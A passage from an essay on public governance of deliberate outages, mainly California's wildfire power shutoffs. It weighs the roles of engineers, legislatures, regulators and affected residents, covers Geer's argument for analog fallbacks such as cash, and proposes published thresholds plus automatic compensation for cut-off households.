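I find the second reply stronger, though it depends on a regulator that acts in time. The government and Microsoft settled in 2001, after Netscape had lost most of its users. The safest boundaries are probably those with published rules that apply to the owner's products as well as everyone else's, since outsiders can then check for favouritism without proving a motive. The same test would help with security gaps. A company that blocks a rival's software "for safety" should be able to show that its own meets the same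 conditions.

### Experts, elected bodies and the people affected

Engineers can estimate how likely a fire is and how many people a shutoff will reach, but they can't measure how many hours without power are worth a given reduction in fire risk. When they choose a threshold, they make policy that nobody voted on. Mulligan and Bamberger (2018), in *Saving Governance-By-Design*, argue that building values into technology is becoming a central way of making policy, while courts, agencies and legislatures discuss it only haphazardly.

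Elected bodies can settle such questions with more authority, but voters who will never lose electricity can outvote those who will. Legislatures also work slowly, and few members would want to study relay settings, so they are better suited to deciding which harms matter most than to choosing specific voltages.

The people affected know things that neither group does. In the Californian proceedings, the council of Acton, a small rural town, explained that phones there stopped working within hours of a shutoff and that many residents drew their water from electric wells. TURN, a group that represents customers, focused on asking the companies how they had weighed the benefits of a shutoff against its dangers. They gave it no analysis, and the commission called TURN's work particularly persuasive. But every district would prefer the gap to go somewhere else, so the people affected cannot each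 have a veto.

Outsiders need more say when the people affected cannot easily leave. Cloudflare decides by itself that free customers receive its changes first, but those customers can move to another company. A household in the Californian hills cannot choose another power line.

Geer would add people who prefer to live outside digital systems, a group that designers of those systems easily forget. He thinks the analog fallbacks he wants for security would also protect these people's freedom. Their use of the fallbacks would help everyone else, since paying in cash keeps tills, change and trained staff in use. In 2018 Massachusetts was the only US state that required shops to accept cash. Geer compares dependence on a single technology to dependence on a monopoly, and thinks a free country should not force its citizens to choose between that technology and a medieval life.

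Geer argues that people who refuse to go online help preserve a fallback for everyone else, though they are usually seen as a burden. Serving them does cost money, since every shop that takes cash has to count and store it. But if Geer is right, that spending gives the majority a fallback as well as preserving the minority's freedom. His argument is weaker where the analog system has come to rely on the digital one. Cash is of limited use in a blackout if the till will not open and the cash machine is dead.

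### Public rules, private operation

Splitting the decision gives each group the part it is best placed to make.

| Question | When to settle it | Who should settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms count, and how heavily? | Well in advance | An elected body or its regulator, in public |
| Who may lose service, for how long, and with what fallback? | In advance, with regular review | The regulator, after hearing local governments and the people at risk |
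| Has the threshold been reached? | On the day | Engineers, or an automatic breaker |
| Was the gap justified, and who is owed money? | Afterwards | Somebody who does not run the system |

Speed is the strongest argument for this arrangement, because nobody can hold a hearing during a fast cascade. The choice of whom to protect has to be made before one starts, and American stock exchanges already work roughly this way.

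California's experience shows how the split can fail. By 2019 the commission had told the companies to weigh the harm, use shutoffs as a last resort, and report within ten business days. But it had given them no figures for the harm and did not check their reasoning before they acted. The company that made the decision also bore few of the consequences. A better version would require the threshold and the value placed on each kind of harm to be published before the fire season, so that anyone could check the calculation.

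It would also automatically pay the people who are cut off, at a set rate. In the example of 100,000 households, a payment of $100 each would raise the company's threshold from 0.07 points to slightly above 1, which is roughly the level that serves the public interest. Too high a payment would make the company reluctant to cut the power when it should. It seems fair to charge the customers whom the shutoff protected, but if the company can pass the cost on to them, it no longer has a reason to be careful. Charging shareholders first and reviewing the rate every year seems the better compromise.

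Rules written in advance will sometimes fit badly, as when Spain's grid had defences against a shortage of power but the problem was too much voltage. Engineers therefore need permission to depart from the rules in an emergency, but they should have to publish their reasons within days, in enough detail for a group like TURN to challenge them.
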